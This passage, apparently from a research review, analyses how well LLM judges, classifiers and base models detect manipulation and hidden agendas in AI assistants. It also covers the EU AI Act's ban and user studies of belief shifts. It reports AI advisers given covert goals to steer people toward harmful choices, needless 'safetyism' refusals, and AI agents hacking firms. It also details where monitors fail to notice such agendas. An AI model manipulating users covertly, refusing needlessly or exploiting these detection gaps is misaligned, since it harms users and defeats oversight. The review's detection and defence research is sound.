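A filter whose judge reads hints literally would miss "Your surgeon has done this hundreds of times" when it is used to pressure a patient to skip a second opinion, while one whose judge over-reads would flag a friendly offer to carry the shopping. In Arai and Ren's test, prompts that discouraged unsupported or hostile interpretations helped small models but made little difference to larger ones.

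### Noticing a hint unasked

In all of these tests, the model interprets a specified remark by choosing from a list of meanings, one of which is correct. A filter has to identify which sentences need interpreting and work out the hidden message without such a list.

Llama 3.3 70B took part in both kinds of test. It did very well on the English indirect-speech task in PILAPS, though not on the yes-or-no replies, and caught only 38% of the subtle news texts in Persuaficial. Part of the explanation may be that it seldom looks for hints. Suppose that it understood subtle texts as well as it understood indirect speech. If it looked for an implied meaning in 40% of them and understood 95% of those it examined, it would catch 38%:

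0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

The figures don't prove this. If the model correctly interpreted only 65% of the texts it checked for a hint, the same rate as for the yes-or-no replies, it would have had to check about 58% of the texts. News passages also differ from everyday remarks, and the model's poor results on sitcom dialogues suggest that it often misinterprets longer texts. The cautious prompt may also have made it answer no when it had detected something.

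A developer could separate these explanations by asking a judge both whether a passage contains persuasion and what its writer wants readers to think of the council. If the judge answered "no" to the first question but "that it doesn't care about residents" to the second, it would have understood the hint, but either hadn't checked for one when asked about persuasion or hadn't counted it as persuasion. A judge that got both wrong would need to get better at inferring what a passage implies.

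Research on ordinary chatbot replies offers some indirect support for the distinction. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied messages that imply a need without stating it, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment," a veiled request for guidance. People rated the models' replies as more relevant and better overall when the prompt drew attention to the implied intent. In a follow-up, new participants compared replies written with and without this prompting side by side, and more often preferred the ones written with it.

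The models evidently hadn't fully used the hints on their own. But the special prompt also gave them more guidance about how to answer, which might have improved the replies even without any hint. And the experiment tested whether a chatbot responds well to its user's hints, whereas a filter has to find hints in the chatbot's own replies.

### Guilt, fear and other emotional pressure

A test of emotional pressure comes closer to what a filter does, because it separates noticing a tactic from locating it. *From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) used 238 Polish dialogues in which one person puts emotional pressure on another. Annotators marked 11 techniques, including guilt, shame, fear, anticipated regret and appeals to love. Three psychologists then checked and corrected the labels.

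Language models first read each dialogue and named the techniques in it. For each technique that a model named correctly, the researchers then gave the model an example and asked it to find the words that expressed the technique in the dialogue.

| Model | Recall, naming techniques | Precision, naming techniques | Recall, finding the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| o3 | 50% | 63% | 68% |
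| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 50% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 51% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5% | 35% | 75% |

GPT-4o found only 15% of the techniques, but located most of the right words for those it did find. The difference was even larger for Mixtral. This fits the idea that models can recognise a tactic once someone points it out. However, the second step used only cases the model had already got right, and these were probably the easier ones. Giving every model every technique would be a fairer test.

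The first-step figures are probably too high. The dataset includes only dialogues in which at least one model correctly identified a technique, so it leaves out those in which every model failed to do so. Real conversations may include many such dialogues, which would lower recall.

Even a correct flag wouldn't always mean that someone did something wrong. In one dialogue, a person holding a knife talks about death. The other person, whom the first calls "doctor", says, "I can love you. We can work together." The annotators correctly marked this as an appeal to love, but few people would want a filter to remove words that might stop someone from using a knife.

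### Telling manipulation from argument

A filter that only detected persuasion would flag good arguments along with bad ones. In *SafePersuasion*, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to separate manipulation from rational persuasion. They labelled 1,887 short ChangeMyView comments, 722 of them as manipulative. Their rational category covers evidence, logical reasoning, personal stories and thought-provoking questions. The manipulative category covers appeals to authority, negative emotions, scarcity, conformity, hostility towards outsiders and preference for the status quo.

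The table compares prompts that contained only definitions with prompts that also included four labelled comments. The false-positive rate, calculated from the study's precision and recall, is the share of rational comments that the model classified as manipulative.

| Model and prompt | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, definitions only | 79.5% | 61.5% | 31% |
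| GPT-4.1, with examples | 72.2% | 65.7% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, definitions only | 89.9% | 53.4% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, with examples | 58.8% | 66.7% | 18% |

Given only definitions, both models wrongly flagged comments more often than they missed manipulative ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku called almost half of the rational comments manipulative. The Persuaficial judges were told to say no when unsure, and most of their errors on subtle texts were missed persuasion. The two studies used different texts and questions, but changing the prompt alone can greatly change a judge's errors. Adding four examples to Claude 3.5 Haiku's prompt cut both its false-positive rate and its recall by about 31 percentage points.

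If 2% of the comments in real traffic were manipulative, GPT-4.1's precision would be about 5% with definitions alone and only about 6% with the examples added.

Some of these errors may be disagreements about what manipulation is. Under the study's definitions, "If you drive home drunk, you could kill someone" counts as manipulation because it is a negative emotional appeal, even though the statement is true and the fear is justified. Someone who thinks of manipulation as trickery would call it a good argument. The two annotators, both study authors, reached a kappa of about 0.7 after several rounds of discussion. They then split the remaining 1,700 comments, so only one person labelled each.

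The choice of comments also favoured the judges. Kong and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini screen thousands of comments, and discarded those that either model classed as not persuasive. As in the Polish dataset, this would have removed much of the persuasion that models fail to notice. A developer who wants to measure recall on hints would need people to label a random sample of real replies that no model had screened.

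## Ten kinds of hidden agenda, with and without a description to look for

The judges that looked for subtle persuasion and manipulation had definitions or lists of techniques in their prompts. A developer may not know in advance how an assistant will try to influence its users, and so may have no list to provide. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how much LLM judges depend on a description of what to look for. They studied "hidden intentions", covert goals that shape a model's replies and can affect what users believe or do.

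### The categories and the test set

The researchers drew ten categories from work in psychology, communication and political science.

| Category | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges so heavily that it commits to nothing |
| Authority bias | Claims expertise or credentials that the model doesn't have |
| Safetyism | Refuses harmless questions or moralises about them |
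| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement among experts or the public |
| Unsafe coding | Supplies insecure code |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotes a product while appearing neutral |
| Political manipulation | Favours one ideology while appearing neutral |
| Selective personalisation | Flatters users and confirms what they already think |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses fear, guilt or affection |
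| Disinformation and bias | States false or slanted claims with confidence |

This list covers more than steering language. Insecure code can harm a user without persuading anyone, and a needless refusal mostly withholds information.

To check that the categories occur in public models, the researchers wrote five prompts for each category and tried them on three models. Every model produced at least one matching reply. Some examples are convincing, such as Grok 3 telling a user who had ordered a large pizza that they were "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". Others are doubtful. A very small DeepSeek model, asked to compare two makes of car, wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which the researchers interpret as promoting the other make. But the user had asked for a cheap car, so the model may have garbled the request. Because the prompts were meant to bring out the agendas, this test can't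 measure how common they are.

The main test used 4,000 prompts, 400 per category, and about half of the replies contained the agenda. Each category had two settings with different topics. For safetyism, the assistant refused harmless questions about pizza in one setting and about plants in the other. For commercial manipulation, it promoted Mercedes cars or Lenovo laptops.

Srivastav and colleagues treat the test as an easy case because the agendas were overt and each appeared in full in a single reply. They expect filters to do worse on real conversations. Persuaficial supports this, since judges' F1 fell by about a fifth when persuasive texts were toned down.

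Three people judged 10% of the replies without seeing the labels. On average, their majority verdict matched the label for 95% of these replies, ranging from 87.5% for safetyism and unsafe coding to 100% for three other categories. Their agreement with each other (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.47 for unsafe coding to 0.97 for simulated consensus. All three were AI security researchers and two co-wrote the study, so ordinary users might have agreed less.

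### Classifiers that learned the topic

The first filters were classifiers built on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar lists. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt and reply into an embedding, then trained a separate classifier for each category.

These classifiers were very accurate on new replies from the setting they had trained on. They did much worse on agendas from the other setting, where F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories. That test contained only replies with an agenda, so false alarms were impossible and precision was 100% for any classifier that flagged something. F1 then depends only on recall:

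F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall)

An F1 of 0.15 corresponds to a recall of about 8%, so a classifier that had learned to spot refusals about pizza could miss more than nine in ten refusals about plants.

The classifiers also flagged innocent replies that resembled the manipulative ones in vocabulary or style. Srivastav and colleagues give the example of a user asking what right-wing extremists think about immigration. An accurate answer has to describe those views, so it shares many words with a reply that promotes them. The classifiers stayed more reliable on a few categories in the unfamiliar setting, but the researchers found that this was because the replies contained stock phrases.

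The test's design may have made the failure worse, because the training data included innocent replies from the second setting but none with hidden agendas. A classifier could have learned that anything resembling that setting was innocent. More varied training might help, and the fine-tuned classifiers in the sales study did almost as well on subjects left out of their training.

### What a description is worth

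The LLM judges read the prompt and the reply with up to three sets of instructions, which described the one category to look for, defined all ten categories, or asked about manipulation in general. "Missed" is the share of hidden agendas that a judge did not flag, and "false alarms" is its false-positive rate.

| Judge | One category: missed | One category: false alarms | All ten: missed | All ten: false alarms | General: missed | General: false alarms |
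|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 9% | 29% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 18% | 21% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 33% | 13% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | – | – | 2% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15% | 8% | – | – | 40% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 44% | – | – | 1% | 90% |

When judging without a description, Claude Opus 4 caught nearly every agenda but flagged two-thirds of the innocent replies, while OpenAI's o3 raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the agendas. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but the researchers found no consistent advantage from this. They also read the reasoning of another such model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often rationalized manipulative replies as harmless.

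Srivastav and colleagues conclude that defining all ten categories helps, though less than naming the right one, because F1 rose for all three models they tested. But when half the replies in a test have a hidden agenda, F1 can rise simply because a model flags more replies. Recall minus the false-positive rate went from 61 to 62 points for GPT-4.1 and from 63 to 61 for GPT-5.4, so the definitions mainly made these two models flag more. Only o3 clearly improved at distinguishing replies with a hidden agenda from those without, going from 45 points to 54.

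The averages also hide large differences between categories. This table shows the share of agendas that o3 missed.

| Category | One category | All ten | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | 51% | 75% | 100% |
| Safetyism | 1% | 72% | 88% |
| Selective personalisation | 56% | 67% | 86% |
| Unsafe coding | 8% | 7% | 69% |
| Simulated consensus | 0% | 4% | 53% |
| Commercial manipulation | 64% | 63% | 44% |
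| Emotional manipulation | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Political manipulation | 3% | 7% | 24% |
| Disinformation and bias | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| Authority bias | 3% | 3% | 11% |

With general instructions, o3 missed an average of 86% in the top four rows and 30% in the other six. Many people would also hesitate to describe a vague answer about exercise or a refusal to discuss pizza as manipulation. In these categories, the description helps the judge notice the behavior, but it also tells the judge what the researchers count as manipulation, so some of the 52% is probably disagreement over the word.

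That can't explain why o3 missed invented consensus about half the time without a description but never with one. Inventing a consensus is plainly misleading, and the model could evidently recognise it when the prompt told it to look.

Giving GPT-4.1 the description of commercial manipulation raised its miss rate from under 4% to 32%, though it also lowered its false alarm rate from 32% to 13%. One possible reason for the extra misses is that the category concerns subtle promotion, while many of the test replies praised Mercedes quite openly. A judge that took the description literally might have passed them for not being subtle.

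### From recall to precision

Half of the replies in this test had an agenda, which is probably far more than in real traffic. We can work out what the same judge would do at another base rate by counting its flags. Suppose it reads *N* replies, of which a share *b* are real cases. With recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*:

correct flags = *N* × *b* × *R*

false alarms = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *F*

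Dividing the correct flags by the total number of flags cancels out *N* and gives the usual formula for precision.

GPT-4.1 had a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 10% when it knew the category. In 10,000 replies, it would do the following:

| Base rate | Real cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,400 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 440 | 950 | 32% |
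| 1% | 100 | 88 | 990 | 8% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but the innocent replies increasingly outnumber the real cases. Dividing correct flags by false alarms shows how much it would have to improve:

correct flags ÷ false alarms = (*R* ÷ *F*) × (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*))

At a base rate of 1%, the last term is 1 ÷ 99. For half of the flags to be correct, recall must be 99 times the false-positive rate. With recall at 88%, that means wrongly flagging no more than 0.9% of innocent replies. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the limit is about 0.1%.

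GPT-4.1 seemed to meet even this standard on simulated consensus, where it caught every case and raised no false alarms. But that category had only about 200 innocent replies, so the result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. At a 1% base rate, that would give a precision of about 40%. Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 innocent replies with no false alarms.

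Low base rates also change which judge looks best. If 1% of replies had an agenda and the judges had only general instructions, precision would be about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4, 4% for GPT-4.1, 7% for GPT-5.4 and 12% for o3. Srivastav and colleagues cite GPT-5.4's slightly lower F1 (0.75, against 0.77 for GPT-4.1) as evidence that more capable models don't close the gap. But in realistic traffic a developer might prefer GPT-5.4, because it halves the false alarms and misses only seven more agendas in every hundred. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the best models, so the comparison is weak evidence about judges available at the end of 2026.

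A second judge could recheck the flagged replies. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the pair would catch 77% of agendas and wrongly flag 1% of innocent replies. If 1% of all replies had an agenda, the share of flagged replies that had one would rise from 8% to 44%. But judges often make the same mistakes. On authority bias, seven of the ten judges in the main comparison had a false-positive rate of 6%, or 12 replies out of 200. They may all have flagged the same 12, in which case using another of the seven as the second judge would have cleared none of them.

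Some of those 12 may also be real agendas mislabeled as innocent, which would make the true false-positive rate lower than the measured one. But GPT-5.4 flagged none of the replies labeled innocent in this category, so the labels may be right.

### Giving the judge something to compare

A judge that reads only one reply has to infer what a straightforward answer would have looked like. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) introduces JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives), a method that gives the judge a second answer for comparison. The assistant answers the same question again with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to make it more honest. The judge then scores the original reply with the more honest one beside it.

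A blog post by the same researchers, *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* (2025), gives an example from an earlier version of the work. A user asks how to improve their academic writing, and the reply subtly promotes help from AI. The judge rated the reply's manipulation at 3 when it read the reply alone, and at 7 when it could compare it with a second answer.

For the full test, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answered each question once normally and once manipulatively. The researchers began with 13 kinds of manipulation but left four out of the detection test, because the normal answers in those categories were sometimes manipulative too, or the manipulation was too subtle to detect. That left 360 pairs of answers. Average AUROC over the remaining nine categories rose from 89.3% to 94.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.9% to 92.9% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing the most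 ambiguous categories probably raised all four figures.

The comparison didn't help every judge. The next table pools all the categories, which lowers GPT-4.1's scores somewhat. It also adds a second test, in which the assistant flattered people about their poems.

| Judge | Manipulation, reply alone | Manipulation, with alternative | Flattery, reply alone | Flattery, with alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
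| GPT-4.1 nano | 81.3% | 73.0% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6% | 91.1% | 95.7% | 90.7% |

GPT-4.1 already detected flattery well, and the alternative made it slightly worse at this. On manipulation, nearly all of its improvement came from the 65 pairs that it had ranked wrongly or couldn't separate when it read each reply alone. AUROC rose from 48.5% to 81.5% on those pairs and from 93.0% to 94.5% on the other 295. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that some of the gain on the 65 pairs is to be expected, because a judge will usually do better on any second attempt at pairs chosen for its mistakes.

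A developer can add a steering vector to its own model, but an outside auditor usually can't, because the method requires access to the model's internal workings. Asking the assistant to be objective and honest, then showing the judge that answer, raised GPT-4.1's pooled AUROC from 84.6% to 87.6%, a little under half of the gain from the steering vector. Showing the judge another ordinary answer lowered the score to 77.8%, so the judge benefits only if the alternative is more honest.

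Human readers supported the labels overall, rating the manipulative answer as more manipulative than the normal one about 92% of the time across the nine categories. They agreed much less when ranking three versions of each answer (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23). Eshuijs and colleagues report AUROC but not the false-positive rate at a chosen threshold, so we can't work out JUSSA's precision at a 1% base rate. As a filter, JUSSA would also need a second answer to every question, which takes compute beyond what the judge uses.

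### Reading many answers with a base model

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used one to look for agendas without asking it for a verdict. The base model reads a description of an assistant, then a question, and calculates how probable the assistant's actual answer is. It does this with two descriptions, for example one of an assistant that secretly wants to harm its user and one of an ordinary assistant:

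score = log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | ordinary description)

A positive score means the answer is more likely after the harmful description. A single answer is weak evidence, so Amram adds up the scores of 30 answers.

The test answers came from two versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. One had a secret goal of harming the user but instructions to behave helpfully, and the other had no such goal. Both gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed any answer that looked harmful or unusual, and wrote that he could see no sign of a secret intention in the rest.

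The base model distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 94% across 30 answers. When prompted to say which version had written each answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48% and the assistant version of Olmo scored 36%. The base model also distinguished the harmful wish from a secret wish to become the user's closest friend, with an AUROC of 88%. The better of the two prompted models scored 64% on that comparison.

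Much of this power comes from adding up weak evidence. In another of Amram's tests, the base model had to tell from lists of numbers whether their author loved owls or trains. Its AUROC was 62% with one list and 96% with 30. If the scores follow a bell curve and each list adds independent evidence, the distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of lists. Starting from 62%, this predicts about 95% for 30 lists, close to the measured 96%.

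Like the LLM judges, the base model needs a description of what to look for. When Amram replaced the harmful description with a general one of an assistant with a hidden intention, the base model still picked out the secretly harmful version, with an AUROC of 95%. But it also picked out an assistant instructed to express its love of owls, which had no hidden intention, with an AUROC of 100%. With the general description, the base model mostly detected that the assistant had special instructions, which is true of nearly every assistant a business puts on its website.

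When Amram gave the base model six possible sets of instructions, it chose the right set 56% of the time based on 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing. An investigator could use this kind of test to narrow a list of suspicions.

The method can't serve as an output filter for single replies, because it needs many answers from the same assistant. The answers in the harm test also contained nothing that would influence a reader, so the base model was detecting traces of the instructions rather than language that steers readers. Amram tested only small models whose agendas came from instructions. An agenda learned in training might leave different traces or none.

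### What the EU prohibits

Srivastav and colleagues argue that poor detection undermines the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 5 bans some manipulative systems. The ban has applied since February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
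2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is that the system must appreciably impair people's "ability to make an informed decision" and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made (full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, because an effect is enough.

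A separate ban covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances, again where the harm is significant. It might apply to an assistant that used a customer's poverty to push a dangerous choice. Distress alone is not on the list, so a similar push on an anxious customer would probably be banned only if it met the four conditions above.

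According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), neither ban covers lawful persuasion, or manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to assess each case individually. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives this figure for the newest additions to Article 5.

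Most of the replies in the hidden-intentions test would break neither ban, because refusing to discuss pizza or praising a Lenovo laptop doesn't significantly harm anyone. Even with a perfect detector for the ten categories, a regulator would still have to show that the replies had distorted decisions and were likely to cause serious harm.

### Can a regulator enforce the ban without a detector?

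Srivastav and colleagues write that the ban "presumes detection capabilities that current methods do not yet provide". Their results support the claim that current methods lack these capabilities for detectors that read replies without knowing what to look for. None of the judges they tested would be precise at a base rate of 1%.

The first half is less convincing, because a regulator has other evidence. The assistants in the sales study had their goals written in a system prompt, so an investigator who obtained that prompt could read the goal there instead of inferring it from replies. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that AI companies must document certain information, that the Commission can interview their staff during investigations, and that it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Since August 2026, the Commission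 has also been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

An investigation also often begins with a complaint, which tells the investigators what to look for. They could then give the judge a specific description, as in the tests where GPT-4.1 caught 88% of agendas. A precision of 8% would be far too low for blocking replies automatically, but may be good enough for choosing which ones to read. Investigators who read all 1,078 flagged replies in the example would find 88 of the 100 real cases, whereas 1,078 replies chosen at random would contain about 11.

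Investigators also don't have to classify every reply correctly to show that an assistant has an agenda. Suppose they give the same 10,000 prompts to the suspected assistant and to a version without the suspected goal, and the same judge checks both sets of replies. The judge would flag about 10% of the clean version's replies. If 5% of the suspected assistant's replies had an agenda, the judge would flag about 13.9% of them overall. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than one percentage point. If only 1% had an agenda, the difference would be 0.8 points, and the investigators would need about 100,000 replies from each version to be confident of it. The comparison also requires a clean version whose innocent replies are flagged as often as the suspected assistant's innocent replies.

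The researchers' argument is strongest for agendas that nobody wrote down. A model may learn in training to flatter or alarm users because they respond well to it. No system prompt would reveal this goal, and staff who had not noticed it could not report it. The ban still covers such a system if its effect is harmful enough, but the first evidence would have to come from its replies or the people it affected.

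The Act's early enforcement doesn't yet show how regulators would handle such a case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies' AI agents had hacked other firms and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Hacking leaves records on the victim's computers, whereas a person talked into a bad decision by an assistant may believe the decision was their own.

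## Whether what filters flag is what changes people's minds

Researchers usually measure a filter's recall against labels that record whether a text looks manipulative. But most of the harm comes from how steering changes a reader's beliefs and choices, so a filter could catch every reply that looks manipulative and still miss many that change minds. To find out how often the flagged replies are the ones that change minds, researchers have to measure people's beliefs before and after a conversation and compare the change with what the filter flagged.

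### Beliefs before and after a chat

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how much the beliefs of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain shifted over a conversation with GPT-4o. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged five to ten pairs of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The belief shift is the difference between the two ratings.

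The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the assistant. Two had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, such as encouraging unnecessary spending. Two had a hidden aim meant to help the user, such as pointing out cheaper options, and two had no hidden aim. One version in each pair also received the participant's personal profile. The resulting dataset is called PUPPET.

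GPT-4o then used detection prompts from four earlier projects to score every conversation. The table shows how closely the scores tracked the size of the belief shift in either direction. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the prompt looks for | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Any persuasion strategy | −0.02 |
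| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness (average) | −0.021 |
| Lying | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, as in courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, as in film dialogue | −0.022 |

With this many conversations, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.06 in either direction, so only the persuasiveness rating stands out. Even that rating accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how far people's views moved (0.137² ≈ 0.019).

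The prompts could still be good at finding manipulation, because honest advice also changes minds and the dataset includes plenty of it. If honest and manipulative assistants shifted beliefs equally, a perfect manipulation detector would have zero correlation with belief change. Shen and colleagues similarly describe existing judges as "linguistic classifiers" rather than "behavioral predictors". A developer can't assume that the conversations a filter flags are the ones that affected users most.

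### Asking a model to predict the shift

The researchers also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the starting rating. Participants' ratings rose by an average of 3.3 points.

| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Typical error, in points | Average predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 6.1 |
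| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 3.2 |

These correlations are much higher than those for the detection prompts, but the predictions were still poor. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting 3.3 points for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22. GPT-4o's error was about 9% lower than that, and Llama's was barely lower. According to the study's abstract, the models systematically underestimate how far people move, but Llama and Gemini overestimated it.

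The comparison also favours the direct predictions, because the detection prompts didn't include the starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points, and people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the second time, whatever happens in between. A formula that used only the starting rating might therefore predict some of the shift, and comparing the models with it would show how much of their accuracy came from the conversation. A filter on a real chatbot wouldn't have the starting rating unless the chatbot first asked users for their opinions.

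### Why fear and guilt may go with failure

Google DeepMind ran a much larger study of its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave their view of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these chat participants. For the other half, they didn't mention tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

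Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus. The petition and the charity were invented, but participants didn't know that until the end.

An LLM judge searched Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found that 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when the model was given only the goal.

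Despite this difference, the two versions of Gemini didn't differ significantly in how often they changed participants' views on policy or got them to act. Both changed views more often than the cards did. In finance, however, the version with manipulative instructions more often strengthened a view that participants already held, and in health it more often reversed one. The manipulative instructions therefore seem to have mattered sometimes, but the judge didn't count cues in finance or health, so the study can't show whether the cues were responsible.

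The researchers then checked which cues occurred in the policy conversations that changed people's minds. Beliefs and behaviour changed less in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt. Beliefs changed more in conversations that used "othering and maligning" (turning people against a group) or making people doubt their surroundings. These results come from a corrected analysis, which the team ran after finding an error in how it had filtered the data.

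A filter for fear and guilt would therefore have flagged conversations that were less likely to change minds. But fear and guilt may not have caused the difference, because nobody assigned the cues at random. Gemini's wording depended on each participant's replies, and it may have appealed to fear when someone resisted. In the invented example below, half of the open-minded participants and a tenth of the stubborn ones change their minds, regardless of the model's wording.

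| Participants | Heard a fear appeal | Of these, changed their minds | Heard none | Of these, changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stubborn | 60 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 open-minded | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| All 200 | 80 | 16 (20%) | 120 | 44 (37%) |

Fear has no effect here, but it seems to nearly halve the success rate because the model uses it mostly on stubborn people. The positive correlations could mislead in the same way. For example, a participant who already distrusts officials might both prompt the model to attack them and be easier to convince.

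Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. To measure a cue's effect, researchers would have to assign it at random, as in the companion-app farewell experiments.

### Harmful advice that people found helpful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to different advisers. Participants considered imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product with signs of being a scam, one over the user's budget and one with a subscription that would become expensive. Participants rated all four options, exchanged at least ten messages with an adviser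 based on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

A neutral adviser tried to help. A second adviser had a hidden goal, worth 100 points, of getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
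| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, with 62.3% switching to a harmful option after advice with a hidden goal and 35.8% after neutral advice. The hidden goal had a large effect in both sets of figures.

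Most people still found the manipulative advisers helpful, so a developer who relied on user ratings could easily overlook the manipulation. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of participants with the second adviser and 28.9% of those with the third mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one. The list of tactics therefore seems to have made the adviser's motive easier to notice without leading more people to switch to harmful options.

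Tactics may still be useful, since the second adviser may have used many of the same ones without a list. GPT-4o's training data included a great deal about persuasion, and both manipulative advisers had information about the participant's personality and instructions to consider how it might make the participant vulnerable.

The third adviser's choice of tactics also shows what a filter would need to recognise. In the purchase scenarios, 29.8% of its replies tried to create pleasant feelings, 23.1% diverted attention and 15.8% offered justifications. Only 2.4% used guilt and 3.0% used urgency. In the emotional scenarios, 5.1% used guilt and 0.3% used urgency. A filter that caught every use of guilt and urgency, but no other tactic, would have flagged at most about 5% of this adviser's replies in either setting.

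The sample was small, and participants had nothing at stake in their choices. Still, many moved toward harmful options after conversations that contained little obvious pressure.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together dozens of experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute, with more than 80,000 participants, on what makes AI persuasive. In three of the largest, the institute tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues describe the main finding as the importance of factual richness, meaning that filling replies with information persuaded people more than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual did. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

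Later experiments by researchers at the institute and several universities support the importance of information. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their topics and prepared in advance. Coached experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster.

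The advantage extended to behaviour. In another experiment, AI raised nearly three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

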